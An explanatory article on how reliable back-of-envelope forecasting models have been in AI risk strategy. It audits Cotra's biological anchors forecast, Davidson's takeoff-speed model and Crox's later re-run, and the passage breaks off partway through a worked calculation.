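# How reliable back-of-envelope quantitative models have been in AI risk strategy

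## What these estimates are and what they are used for

A back-of-envelope model is an estimate made by combining a few rough numbers, many of them based on judgment rather than measurement. It is also called a Fermi estimate, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was good at getting approximate answers from almost no data. In AI risk strategy, the work of deciding what to do about the dangers of advanced AI, people use these models to estimate when very powerful systems will arrive, how fast AI will progress after that, how likely a catastrophe is, and how much extra time a policy would provide.

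An office manager who wants to estimate how many cups of coffee 40 people drink in a month might assume two cups per person per day and multiply by 20 working days to get 40 × 2 × 20 = 1,600 cups. The headcount and the number of working days are facts, but the two cups are a guess. If people drink one or three, the answer is 800 or 2,400, however carefully the manager counted the staff. AI forecasts also combine measured quantities with guesses, and usually one or two of the guesses affect the result far more than everything else.

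These models are called "back-of-envelope" because their inputs are rough, but they can be long. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy, acknowledged in *How We Use Back-of-the-Envelope Calculations in Our Grantmaking* (2025) that most of its calculations would not fit on an envelope, since they often involve dozens of assumptions.

### Why strategists use them

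No society has yet built machines that can do all of its research, so forecasters have no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, as an insurer does for house fires. Holden Karnofsky defended modelling on these grounds in *Forecasting transformative AI*, when he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. He was summarising the biological anchors forecast, which his organisation had produced and which estimates when training a brain-sized AI system will become affordable. He knew of almost no other method that started from facts where it could and from stated assumptions elsewhere. He also valued that critics could dispute each assumption separately and in time test it, which they cannot do with a feeling that AI is close.

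Karnofsky warned readers not to treat the forecast as highly reliable. He listed six extremely uncertain inputs, including how to compare the size of an AI system with that of a brain and how much companies would one day spend on training. He contrasted the forecast with climate models, which are also complex but which many experts have worked on for decades.

Meanwhile, people have to decide what to fund and what to work on. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Biological Anchors* said the 169-page report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with a human's range of abilities), Jurkovic (2026) put the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows development. He therefore advised most non-technical people in AI safety to switch to work that could produce results within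 6 to 12 months, such as lobbying in California. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario based partly on a timeline model.

Lawmakers who set compute thresholds also need forecasts of how many models those thresholds will cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model has high-impact capabilities if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the research institute Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above 10^26 operations would grow from 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030.

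In grantmaking, a decision can depend on the arithmetic. Coefficient Giving considered funding a trial of a cheap statin as an added treatment for tuberculosis. Staff estimated that 5.5 million people might benefit, that 60% of them would take the drug, and that it would cut their mortality by 0.6 percentage points, preventing about 19,900 deaths a year. They valued a one-year head start at $54 billion in the funder's own unit, multiplied by a 40% chance of success and divided by $7 million in costs, which gave a return of about 3,000 times the cost, against a bar of about 2,000. More than a year later, they would have put the chance of success at 30%, the head start at three years and the wait for widespread use at 18 years, where the original model had allowed eight years for the trials. The overall return was higher, but the estimated head start had tripled, even though tuberculosis researchers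 have case counts and mortality records and AI strategists rarely have data as solid.

Someone who distrusts all such numbers still has to choose a career or vote on a law, and does so using an unwritten forecast. This need to forecast justifies modelling in general but not any particular model, which can do harm if readers mistake its guesses for measurements.

### Four kinds of question

Timeline models estimate when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many forecasters now estimate the date of a narrower milestone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this milestone as the point at which a company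 would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from doing a modest share of human work to doing all of it and more. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) suspects that takeoff speed now divides people more than AGI's arrival date does, since many who worry little about catastrophe expect AGI within a few years but expect it to change the physical world slowly. She proposes measuring takeoff speed by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year after AI automates all their intellectual work.

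The dispute over the 2027 forecast shows that the two questions are separate. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that their new evidence concerned only the automation of AI research. Sceptics had long argued that going from there to automating all white-collar work depends on outside factors, such as collecting data in other fields, and evidence about AI research does not address those factors.

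Models of catastrophe usually list the conditions that must all hold for it to happen, give each a probability and multiply the probabilities, as Joseph Carlsmith did in the best-known estimate.

Policy models compare forecast dates with and without a measure. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new top model in their own research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that such a rule would delay the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's separate six-week delay to one training run would gain only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*,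 reached a similar figure for superintelligence (ASI), but they used the AI Futures Project's own model, so the agreement is not an independent check on its assumptions.

### The basic vocabulary

A parameter is a number that a model takes as an input, such as a growth rate or a threshold. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes a forecast that moved partly because two parameters changed. The forecast uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Daniel Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. An automated coder is the milestone at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI programmers, and he cut the time horizon he thought necessary for it from three years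 to one. At a steady four-month doubling time, that second change alone removes 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months. His median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The doubling time comes from data, but the threshold is far closer to a guess. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded that it was unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does.

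A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, defines it as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Training computation is the number of FLOP used to train a system. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training computation of leading language models grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase takes about 17 months.

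Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of AI performance. Its size is disputed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that cluster around three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold or more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates roughly 16- to 60-fold by tracking the models that match a given capability level with the least computation.

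The dispute matters because many models run on effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. With training computation growing fivefold a year, the choice of estimate has this effect:

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 15× | 2.6 years |
| 16× | 80× | 1.6 years |
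| 60× | 300× | 1.2 years |

The higher figures measure how few resources developers need to catch up with existing systems, and may not hold for the most advanced ones. Even so, choosing the bottom row instead of the top one more than halves the estimated wait before the modeller makes any other assumption.

A modeller can give each parameter a single value or a probability distribution, which is a range of values with a weight on each. The choice can reverse a conclusion. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) give a toy example in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a paper on why astronomers see no sign of aliens. In the example, the chance that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.2. If every factor is set to 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 with intelligent life,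 and the probability of having none is 3.7 × 10^-44. They then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew every factor at random from its range and multiplied them. The galaxy was empty in 21.45% of the runs.

Both calculations have the same average, 100 stars. But the median, the value that half of the runs fall below, is only about nine, because a minority of runs with high draws pull the average up. The empty galaxies come from the low tail, the unlikely values at the bottom of the distribution, because the product drops by orders of magnitude when several factors are small together. In AI forecasts, the early tail often matters more than the median. Karnofsky reported roughly a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055 and more than 10% by 2036, and someone preparing for danger has good reason to plan around the 2036 figure.

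Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs to see how far the result moves. Coefficient Giving did this for a grant to validate a handheld scanner for lead in paint, with an estimated return of 6,500 times the cost. Staff found that the return stayed above the funder's bar of about 2,000 times the cost when they set any one parameter to the pessimistic end of its range. But changing one input at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. Halving the share of the lead burden in countries that adopt the scanner, from 20% to 10%, halves the return, and so does halving the share of credit due to its development, from 10% to 5%. Both values lie within the funder's ranges, and together they reduce the return to about 1,600 times the cost, which is below the bar.

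### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a model reliable may mean that its final number was right. The biological anchors forecast looks poor by that standard, because Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges that the forecast's headline date, around the 2050s, no longer seems plausible. But nobody can score a forecast for the 2050s yet, so this verdict only compares an old forecast with newer ones.

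Calling an estimate reliable may mean that its stated uncertainty was right. Weather scientists use the word in nearly this sense. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research defines reliability as the average agreement between forecast and observed values, so rain should fall on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues inferred from a report by the AI measurement organisation METR that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by then was under 4% even in their most aggressive model-based forecast. Events with a 4% probability should still happen about once in 25 times, and METR's own estimate of the total speed-up ranged widely, from 1.3 to 3. Even so, such an unlikely result so soon after the forecast is a bad sign.

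Or they may mean that the model pointed people to the right considerations. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agreed that the model left out factors almost certain to matter and used it only to rule out extreme views, such as a chance of transformative AI by 2036 below 10%. Astral Codex Ten credits the biological anchors report with foreseeing the AI boom and with being right on most of the points its contemporaries attacked. Such credit is easy to give in hindsight, but it deserves weight when the author wrote the consideration down beforehand, others disputed it, and events then settled the matter.

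In meteorology, *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy 1993) similarly distinguishes between how well a forecast matches the forecaster's real judgment, how well it matches events, and how much it benefits the people who use it. The Joint Working Group gives the example of a model that predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots. It scores badly but still helps the forecaster warn the public. A forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season scores well, even though it helps nobody. Because a model can do well on one of the three measures and badly on another, an audit should judge it on all three wherever the evidence allows.

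### The order of an audit

An audit starts with the inputs, because an error there spoils everything downstream.

1. Find the input that decides the answer. Vary the parameters and see which one moves the result most; a long report may spend most of its pages on inputs that hardly matter.
2. Check the starting values and thresholds against measurements. A good growth rate gives a wrong date if it starts from the wrong place.
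3. Test the curve and the code. Ask what justifies the shape of the growth, run the model on past dates to see whether it reproduces what happened (a backcast), and read the program for mistakes.
4. Check multiplied probabilities. Each one should assume that the earlier conditions hold, and the list should not leave out other routes to the same outcome.
5. Score the model against later events, using the words and numbers its author published at the time.
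6. Compare it with rival methods, such as expert surveys, forecasters with a track record and a plain trend line.
7. Decide. If every plausible value of the deciding input leads to the same choice, the model is precise enough for that choice.
8. Organise review, so that outsiders with access to the code and a reason to look can find the errors before anyone acts on them.

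## Finding the input that decides the answer: the biological anchors forecast

The biological anchors forecast suits the first step of an audit because its inputs are public and can now be compared with six years of data. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, posted it on the forum LessWrong in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. She asked when an AI project could afford the computation to train a "transformative model", a single trained system whose copies would together amount to transformative AI. Her answer combines an estimate of how much computation the training takes with a forecast of how much someone will be able to buy.

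### How much computation training would take

Cotra started from the human brain, the one working example of general intelligence. It has roughly 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each fires about once a second. Her colleague Joseph Carlsmith had estimated that one firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP, which puts the brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second, give or take a couple of orders of magnitude. Cotra then added a factor of ten because, as she explained in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, engineers usually do worse than evolution. Eyes, for example, capture more detail than cameras and take less energy to make. Her transformative model would therefore run at about 10^16 FLOP per second.

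Training a system takes far more computation than running it. Cotra assumed that a network of this size would contain about 10^15 adjustable numbers, against 10^11 in GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020. She used research on how language models improve with size to estimate how many examples it takes to set that many numbers. She still had to decide how long an example lasts. A language model gets feedback on every word it predicts, which is about a second of reading. A system playing StarCraft may get feedback only after ten minutes, when it wins or loses, and an animal's genes get feedback once per lifetime. Cotra called the time it takes to get feedback the effective horizon length, which is different from the time horizon defined earlier. Astral Codex Ten's simplified version from 2022 puts training at about 10^30 FLOP multiplied by the horizon in seconds.

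Nobody had studied the effective horizon length directly, so Cotra used three ranges: 1 to 1,000 seconds, 1,000 to a million seconds, and a million to a billion seconds (about 32 years). On a log scale, the midpoint of the medium range is about 30,000 seconds, or nine hours. Multiplying this by 10^30 FLOP per second of horizon gives 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

She also estimated the number in three other ways. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP per second for the 10^9 seconds of childhood and youth performs 10^24 FLOP, not much more than GPT-3's training took. Since machines need far more examples than people, she raised this "lifetime" figure to about 10^28. For evolution, she multiplied the number of animals alive at any moment (about 10^20) by the computation in a nematode worm's nervous system (10^5 FLOP per second) and by the time since neurons appeared (10^16 seconds), which gives 10^41 FLOP. The genome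 anchor assumes a network with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but with a very long horizon.

The medians below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 walkthrough of the model, and the weights from Astral Codex Ten.

| Anchor | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 20% |
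| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%, but both accounts put 65% on the three neural network anchors together.

Cotra set the weights by judgment and called this the "most subjective and fraught" part of the work. She marked down the lifetime anchor because no machine learning system had learned a task from as little experience as a person needs. She also marked down low-cost compute requirements, reasoning that if a million dollars' worth of computation were enough, someone would already have built the system. She reduced this discount as the cost rose, ending it in the tens of billions of dollars. People who expected AI within five years complained that she was nearly ruling out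 their view before looking at the evidence.

### When someone could afford it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so the medium-horizon training run would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Cotra forecast three trends that would close the gap:

- **Spending.** The largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. Spending would then double every two years or so until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
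- **Hardware price.** The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and level off after a millionfold improvement.
- **Algorithmic progress.** The computation needed would halve every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until it had fallen by two orders of magnitude for the lifetime anchor and by up to five for evolution. Cotra said she had "basically made up" these limits.

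In the copy of the spreadsheet that Cotra used in the interview, spending doubles every 2.5 years after 2025 and reaches about $1 trillion in 2050. By then a dollar buys 4 × 10^20 FLOP, so the biggest spender can afford 4 × 10^32. Better algorithms have also lowered the medium-horizon requirement from 3 × 10^34 towards its floor of 3 × 10^31, bringing it within budget. The evolution anchor can never fall below 10^36, so it is still thousands of times too expensive.

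Cotra repeated the comparison for every year and weighted the anchors. According to Epoch AI, this gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median in Cotra's own copy was 2053, which she rounded to 2050.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Most of her reasons concerned the computing requirement. She now thought that a system able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it could speed up everything else, and that it could learn to do this from short examples. She added an anchor for simply scaling up language models to roughly the size of a brain. She also found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times more computation in 2020 than she had assumed. She described her forecasts of spending, price and algorithms as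 simple trendlines that she "didn't put very much thought into". She now expected commercial success to attract more research funding and make progress faster than the old trends. One reader asked under the post whether she still assumed that algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested a doubling every year.

### The gap and the growth

One division is enough to see how much each side of the model matters:

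years to wait = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, supplied the numbers for this calculation in his 2026 retrospective. He puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to AGI in Cotra's model at about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute. Her inputs implied that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, so covering that distance would take about 22 years (12 ÷ 0.56). Epoch AI's later data show growth of 10.7-fold a year, or 1.03 orders of magnitude, which shortens the wait to about 12 years. Counting from 2020, AGI would arrive in 2042 at the first rate and in 2032 at the second.

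A tenfold error in the requirement moves the forecast date by 1.8 years at the slower growth rate and by one year at the faster one. The forecast would therefore hardly have changed if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computation had been wrong by a factor of ten.

Assuming constant growth simplifies Cotra's model. Her spending forecast rises steeply until 2025 and then slows, and all three trends eventually flatten. Her rates after 2025 multiply out to growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate 12 orders of magnitude take about 30 years. This slowdown is a large part of why her median was 2053 rather than 2042.

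The error was much larger in one component of effective compute than in the other. The comparison Alexander used comes from John Crox's 2025 re-run of a successor model. It puts algorithmic progress at 30% a year in the older forecasts and 200% a year in Epoch AI's data, meaning that the same computation went 1.3 times as far each year in the forecasts and three times as far in reality. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 leaves about 2.8 for the yearly growth in computation itself, against an actual 3.6. Part of that smaller gap arose because Cotra left out the lengthening of training runs. Correcting one input at a time gives the following waits:

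| Inputs | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3.6× | 22 |
| Computation corrected | 4.7× | 18 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 12 |

Algorithmic progress alone accounts for more than eight of the ten lost years.

When the interviewer asked which inputs mattered most, Cotra named the brain's computation first and the effective horizon length second. She ranked the horizon highly because it could lie anywhere across nine orders of magnitude, a range that takes 16 years to cross at 3.6-fold annual growth. An input's importance depends on how far it could be wrong as well as on how much a given error changes the answer. But Cotra had spread her probability over the whole range of horizons, so errors at the two ends largely offset each other. Alexander reports that keeping only the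 most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. Cotra gave algorithmic progress no such range, and an error in it shifted almost every anchor in the same direction.

### Where the 30% came from

Cotra wrote in the report that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends". She had spent less time on this component than on any of the model's other three main components.

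Cotra's main source was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six image-classification systems released between 2012 and 2019 and trained each until it could label photographs as well as AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet. The computation required had halved about every 16 months, an efficiency gain of nearly 70% a year. They also pointed to commercial software for a class of optimisation problems, where the time to a solution on fixed hardware had halved every 13 months over 21 years. Cotra knew of one other systematic study, Katja Grace's from 2013, but did not examine it in detail and relied on Paul Christiano's reading of it, which put the halving time between 13 and 36 months.

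She then chose slower rates than her main source had found. She argued that image classification is a narrow problem with a clear score, which large groups of researchers had worked directly to improve. Nobody could work directly on a transformative model because none existed, so progress would have to come indirectly, perhaps through separate work on vision, language and movement. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" here and expected some readers to adjust the figure the other way.

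Had she kept the study's own rate, the simplified calculation would have given 18 years instead of 22, so her downward adjustment added almost four years. The remaining five came from the study itself, which measured the wrong kind of task. Alexander explains that later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress varies by an order of magnitude with the difficulty of the task. Progress looks slower on easy tasks because researchers have already made most of the available improvements, while many remain at the frontier. Cotra had expected progress to be slower on a harder and broader task, but the later evidence points the other way. The highest of the estimates mentioned earlier would shorten the wait to well below 12 years.

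### Why the sensitivity tests gave no warning

Cotra did more than most modellers to let people test her work. She published a spreadsheet for the main inputs and a program for the details, and she changed inputs live in the AXRP interview. Raising the spending available immediately from $1 billion to $100 billion increased the probability of transformative AI within five years from 3% to 10%. If spending doubled every year rather than every 2.5 years, the probability of it arriving by 2036 rose from 20% to 25%. When the interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked what would happen with no algorithmic progress, the probability for 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%, and the probability for 2100 fell from around 80% to 60%.

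That was the right input to test, but the test only lowered it, and a fair test would also have raised it at least as far. The assumed gain of 30% a year is already close to zero, so removing it only lengthens the wait from 22 years to 27 in the simplified calculation. Raising it to the rate Epoch AI later measured shortens the wait by more than eight years.

Changing many inputs together can also hide a sensitive one. In 2022 Alexander entered his own preferences in the spreadsheet. He raised the weights on the lifetime and evolution anchors, cut the limit on spending from 1% of GDP to 0.1%, lowered economic growth from 3% to 2% and slowed the fall in hardware prices. He also restored the faster algorithmic progress that Hernandez and Brown had found. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't "really do much". But his faster algorithms brought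 the date forward while his slower hardware and lower spending pushed it back, so we can learn little from the small net change about how much any one input matters.

The spreadsheet gave so little probability to early dates because of how it treated uncertainty. Alexander notes that it put less than 10% on dates as early as today's median forecasts. Cotra's program used Monte Carlo simulation, drawing the training requirement at random from wide distributions, and the results spanned about 22 orders of magnitude. For spending, price and algorithmic progress, she entered a single forecast for each year. Early AI was therefore possible in her model only if the requirement turned out to be very low. Ten years of 3.6-fold annual growth would raise the roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP of GPT-3 to about 10^29. That covers the middle of the lifetime anchor, which she weighted at 5%, but only the low end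 of the short-horizon anchor.

Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified the problem a few years before Alexander's retrospective. He argued that the model was overconfident because it used fixed values instead of distributions for the halving time of hardware prices and the rate of algorithmic progress.

A toy version shows the effect. Suppose the gap is equally likely to be 8, 12 or 16 orders of magnitude. If growth is fixed at 3.6-fold a year, the gap takes 14, 22 or 29 years to close, so it cannot close within 12. If growth is equally likely to be 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold, the gap closes in under 12 years in two of the six equally likely cases. The probability of an early date rises from zero to a third, although the requirement is no more uncertain than before.

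The faster rate in this example comes from hindsight. A distribution helps only if it is wide enough to contain the true value, and one centred on Cotra's adjusted figure might still have been too narrow. Hobbhahn also guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra had assumed, but he had two more years of data. Knowing that an input is doubtful is also not enough to know which way to correct it. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022) rightly asked for a wider distribution, but it also called her hardware forecast too optimistic and concluded that the date should be later.

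### The dispute over what the miss shows

By 2021, before Jennifer Lin's prize-winning review, almost all the criticism Cotra had received was about the weights on the anchors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the whole method. He argued that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one uses cannot be used to estimate how much the other needs. He added that whoever built AGI first might use a technique to which Cotra's inputs did not apply. Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and predicts that space travel will begin when ships are as big as the moon. Yudkowsky also cited a half-serious law, credited to Charles Platt, that forecasters always place powerful AI 30 years ahead, which Cotra's 2050 forecast matched exactly.

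Karnofsky replied that Cotra had not assumed that today's methods would be the ones to succeed. She had argued that once training a huge network by brute force became affordable, somebody would do it that way or by any cheaper way found in the meantime, so the calculation gave a soft upper limit on the date. He thought Platt's law was a poor fit, since his own median was 40 years away and others who had read the same report had settled on 15 or less. He also defended the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used a similar comparison with the brain to forecast that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Karnofsky thought this was impressively close for a forecast made decades ahead.

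The forecast has held up as an upper limit, since AI arriving in 2030 would not contradict a claim that it should arrive by the 2050s. But a limit that far off is little help in planning for the next ten years. Cotra recommended reading her probabilities as a rough central estimate, and by that standard her 8% probability of AI by 2030 looks poor.

Yudkowsky's date has fared better than his main reason for it. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond the level of GPT-3, and its successors have gone much further. His stronger argument was that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would discover something better during the decades Cotra allowed, and in both cases AI would come before 2050. Alexander thinks this was basically right and that the first possibility is coming true. However, Yudkowsky published few numbers apart from a not entirely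 serious bet at even odds on 2030, so nobody can score his forecast as closely as Cotra's.

A blogger known as nostalgebraist made a narrower complaint, that the elaborate model's results really just depended on the assumption that hardware would keep getting cheaper. One reader replied that, in the model's own output, adding three orders of magnitude of computation raised the probability from 34% to 52%, and adding about four more raised it to 78%. Such increases are expected from a model that spreads its probability over some 20 orders of magnitude, and they mean that each trend matters in proportion to the orders of magnitude it contributes. Hardware did not turn out to be the decisive input. But later data support nostalgebraist's other criticism, made almost in passing, that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers and that Cotra had spent her time "on the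 wrong things".

Alexander defends the model's structure. AI did improve mainly because developers used more computation, and the improvement followed measurable trends. If two inputs had been corrected, or even just the one for algorithmic progress, the 2020 forecast would have looked far-sighted in 2026.

A rebuttal published the same year disputes this. Its author accepts that rough estimates work when each factor is off by a factor of about two, since five such errors usually combine to an error of less than a factor of five. They fail when the estimator does not understand one of the factors. The author sees an anchor that consists mostly of worms as a sign that the process generating the estimates had lost touch with reality. The author compares Alexander's remark that the extreme anchors cancel out to defending an economist whose forecast averages out to normal growth but ranges from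 the Second Coming to the arrival of generous aliens.

The worms did not cause the miss, because the evolution anchor had a weight of only 10%. When Cotra dropped everything except the three neural network anchors, the probability of transformative AI within 30 years stayed about the same. Still, the rebuttal's doubt about the stability of the result is justified. In 2022 Alexander had found it striking that four of the six anchors gave dates within 20 years of 2050. But all six used the same forecasts of spending and hardware prices, and exponential growth turns large differences in required computation into small differences in dates. The short and long horizons differ by five orders of magnitude in computation, but by only nine years if available computation grows 3.6-fold a year. Much of the agreement therefore came from this arithmetic, and it could not reveal an error in the growth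 rate that the anchors shared.

The two sides also disagree about test-time compute, the practice of letting a model work longer before it answers. The rebuttal treats it as the kind of change in method that Yudkowsky had warned about. It cites estimates that GPT-5's training took only two to three times as much computation as GPT-4's, whereas training computation had grown about a hundredfold between earlier generations. Alexander considers this a bend in the trend too small to matter across 12 orders of magnitude. The disagreement is hard to settle because an analyst using the model can always count a new technique as algorithmic progress afterwards. A trend that looks smooth for this reason is weak evidence that anyone could have predicted it.

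Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, replacing her inputs with his own and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same spreadsheet could produce 2030 or 2050, its users did not admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that they still played a central role. His main objection had been that Cotra set the requirement much too high, but according to Epoch AI's data, most of the error was in the growth rate. In the simplified calculation, a gap of between five and six orders of magnitude with 3.6-fold growth gives 2030, and so does a gap of 12 with 16-fold growth. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the date while disagreeing about both the gap and the growth rate.

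## Checking starting values and thresholds: models of takeoff speed

In Cotra's model, AI systems never help to build their successors. Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy, included AI's contribution to AI development in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) to estimate how long takeoff would last. He measured takeoff as the years from when AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it can readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year.

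Nobody has measured how much effective compute either milestone requires. The forecast also depends on how far along the scale today's AI is. When John Crox re-ran the model in 2025, his guess about that starting point changed the forecast date more than all the newer data on growth did.

### Davidson's model

Davidson guessed that full automation would take a training run of 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, and that 20% automation would take 10^32. Effective compute therefore has to grow by four orders of magnitude during takeoff. He considered anything from one to eight plausible, because his evidence was weak and conflicting. GPT-3's training used about 300 times as much computation as GPT-2's, and he guessed that two more improvements of that size might be enough to go from 20% to full automation, which suggests five orders of magnitude. Comparing brain sizes suggests a smaller increase.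 By his figures, a 10% larger brain goes with about five more IQ points, so a brain ten times larger would gain about 120. A network ten times larger needs roughly 100 times the training computation, which gives only two orders of magnitude.

He then estimated how fast AI would cross the gap. Effective compute is the product of software quality, computation per dollar and dollars spent, so its growth rate in orders of magnitude is the sum of theirs. With human investment alone, he expected effective compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap of four orders of magnitude would take eight years (4 ÷ 0.5). A fuller simulation with more bottlenecks gave 12 years.

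AI's own contribution to research shortens this. If AI does half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and output at least doubles. In general, automating a share x of the tasks multiplies output by at least 1/(1 − x). The gain can be larger because AI copies can do far more of their tasks than people did, but the tasks left to people limit it. With Davidson's guess about the strength of that bottleneck, the multiplier is at most 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half the tasks then multiplies output by two to eight, and automating a fifth multiplies it by 1.25 to about two.

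This feedback cut takeoff from 12 years to five. Davidson also ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and the median takeoff was about three years. Of the runs that reached full automation by 2100, a tenth took less than 0.8 years and another tenth took more than 12.5.

The same simulations gave a median date of 2043 for full automation. Davidson's single best guesses gave 2044, or about five years earlier if AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking longer. The online version of the model gives 2040 on its best-guess settings, and later critics usually start from that date.

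Changing one threshold can make takeoff longer but full automation earlier, or the reverse. Suppose full automation still needs 10^36 FLOP but 20% automation needs only 10^30. Takeoff then spans six orders of magnitude and lasts longer, but AI also starts to help with research sooner, so full automation comes earlier. Anyone who calls a value "conservative" therefore has to say whether they mean for the length of takeoff or for the date of full automation.

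Davidson compared the model with the AI of his day. Estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, and he inferred from them that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. He resampled any simulation in which existing AI could automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research.

### Crox's re-run, one change at a time

Crox first replaced the growth rates. By his account, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year on the model's original settings. In Epoch AI's newer data, training compute grew four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improved threefold, which together raised effective compute about 12-fold a year. This change alone moved the model's predicted date for full automation from 2040 to late 2034.

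Crox then changed the starting value to 2.5%, his estimate of the share of AI research tasks that the AI systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate. He had some evidence that the figure was above zero. On METR's tests of research engineering, these systems scored about as well as human experts when both had roughly four hours. He also thought researchers might pay $500 a month for AI help, which is just over 1% of a $500,000 salary. But neither yields 2.5%, and Crox admitted the number was hard to ground in data. He considered 1% to 10% plausible.

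The guess leads to a date in three steps:

1. Crox put the effective compute of the best 2024 systems at about 10^27 FLOP.
2. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% automation takes six orders of magnitude. A system at 2.5% has about 5.3 of them left.
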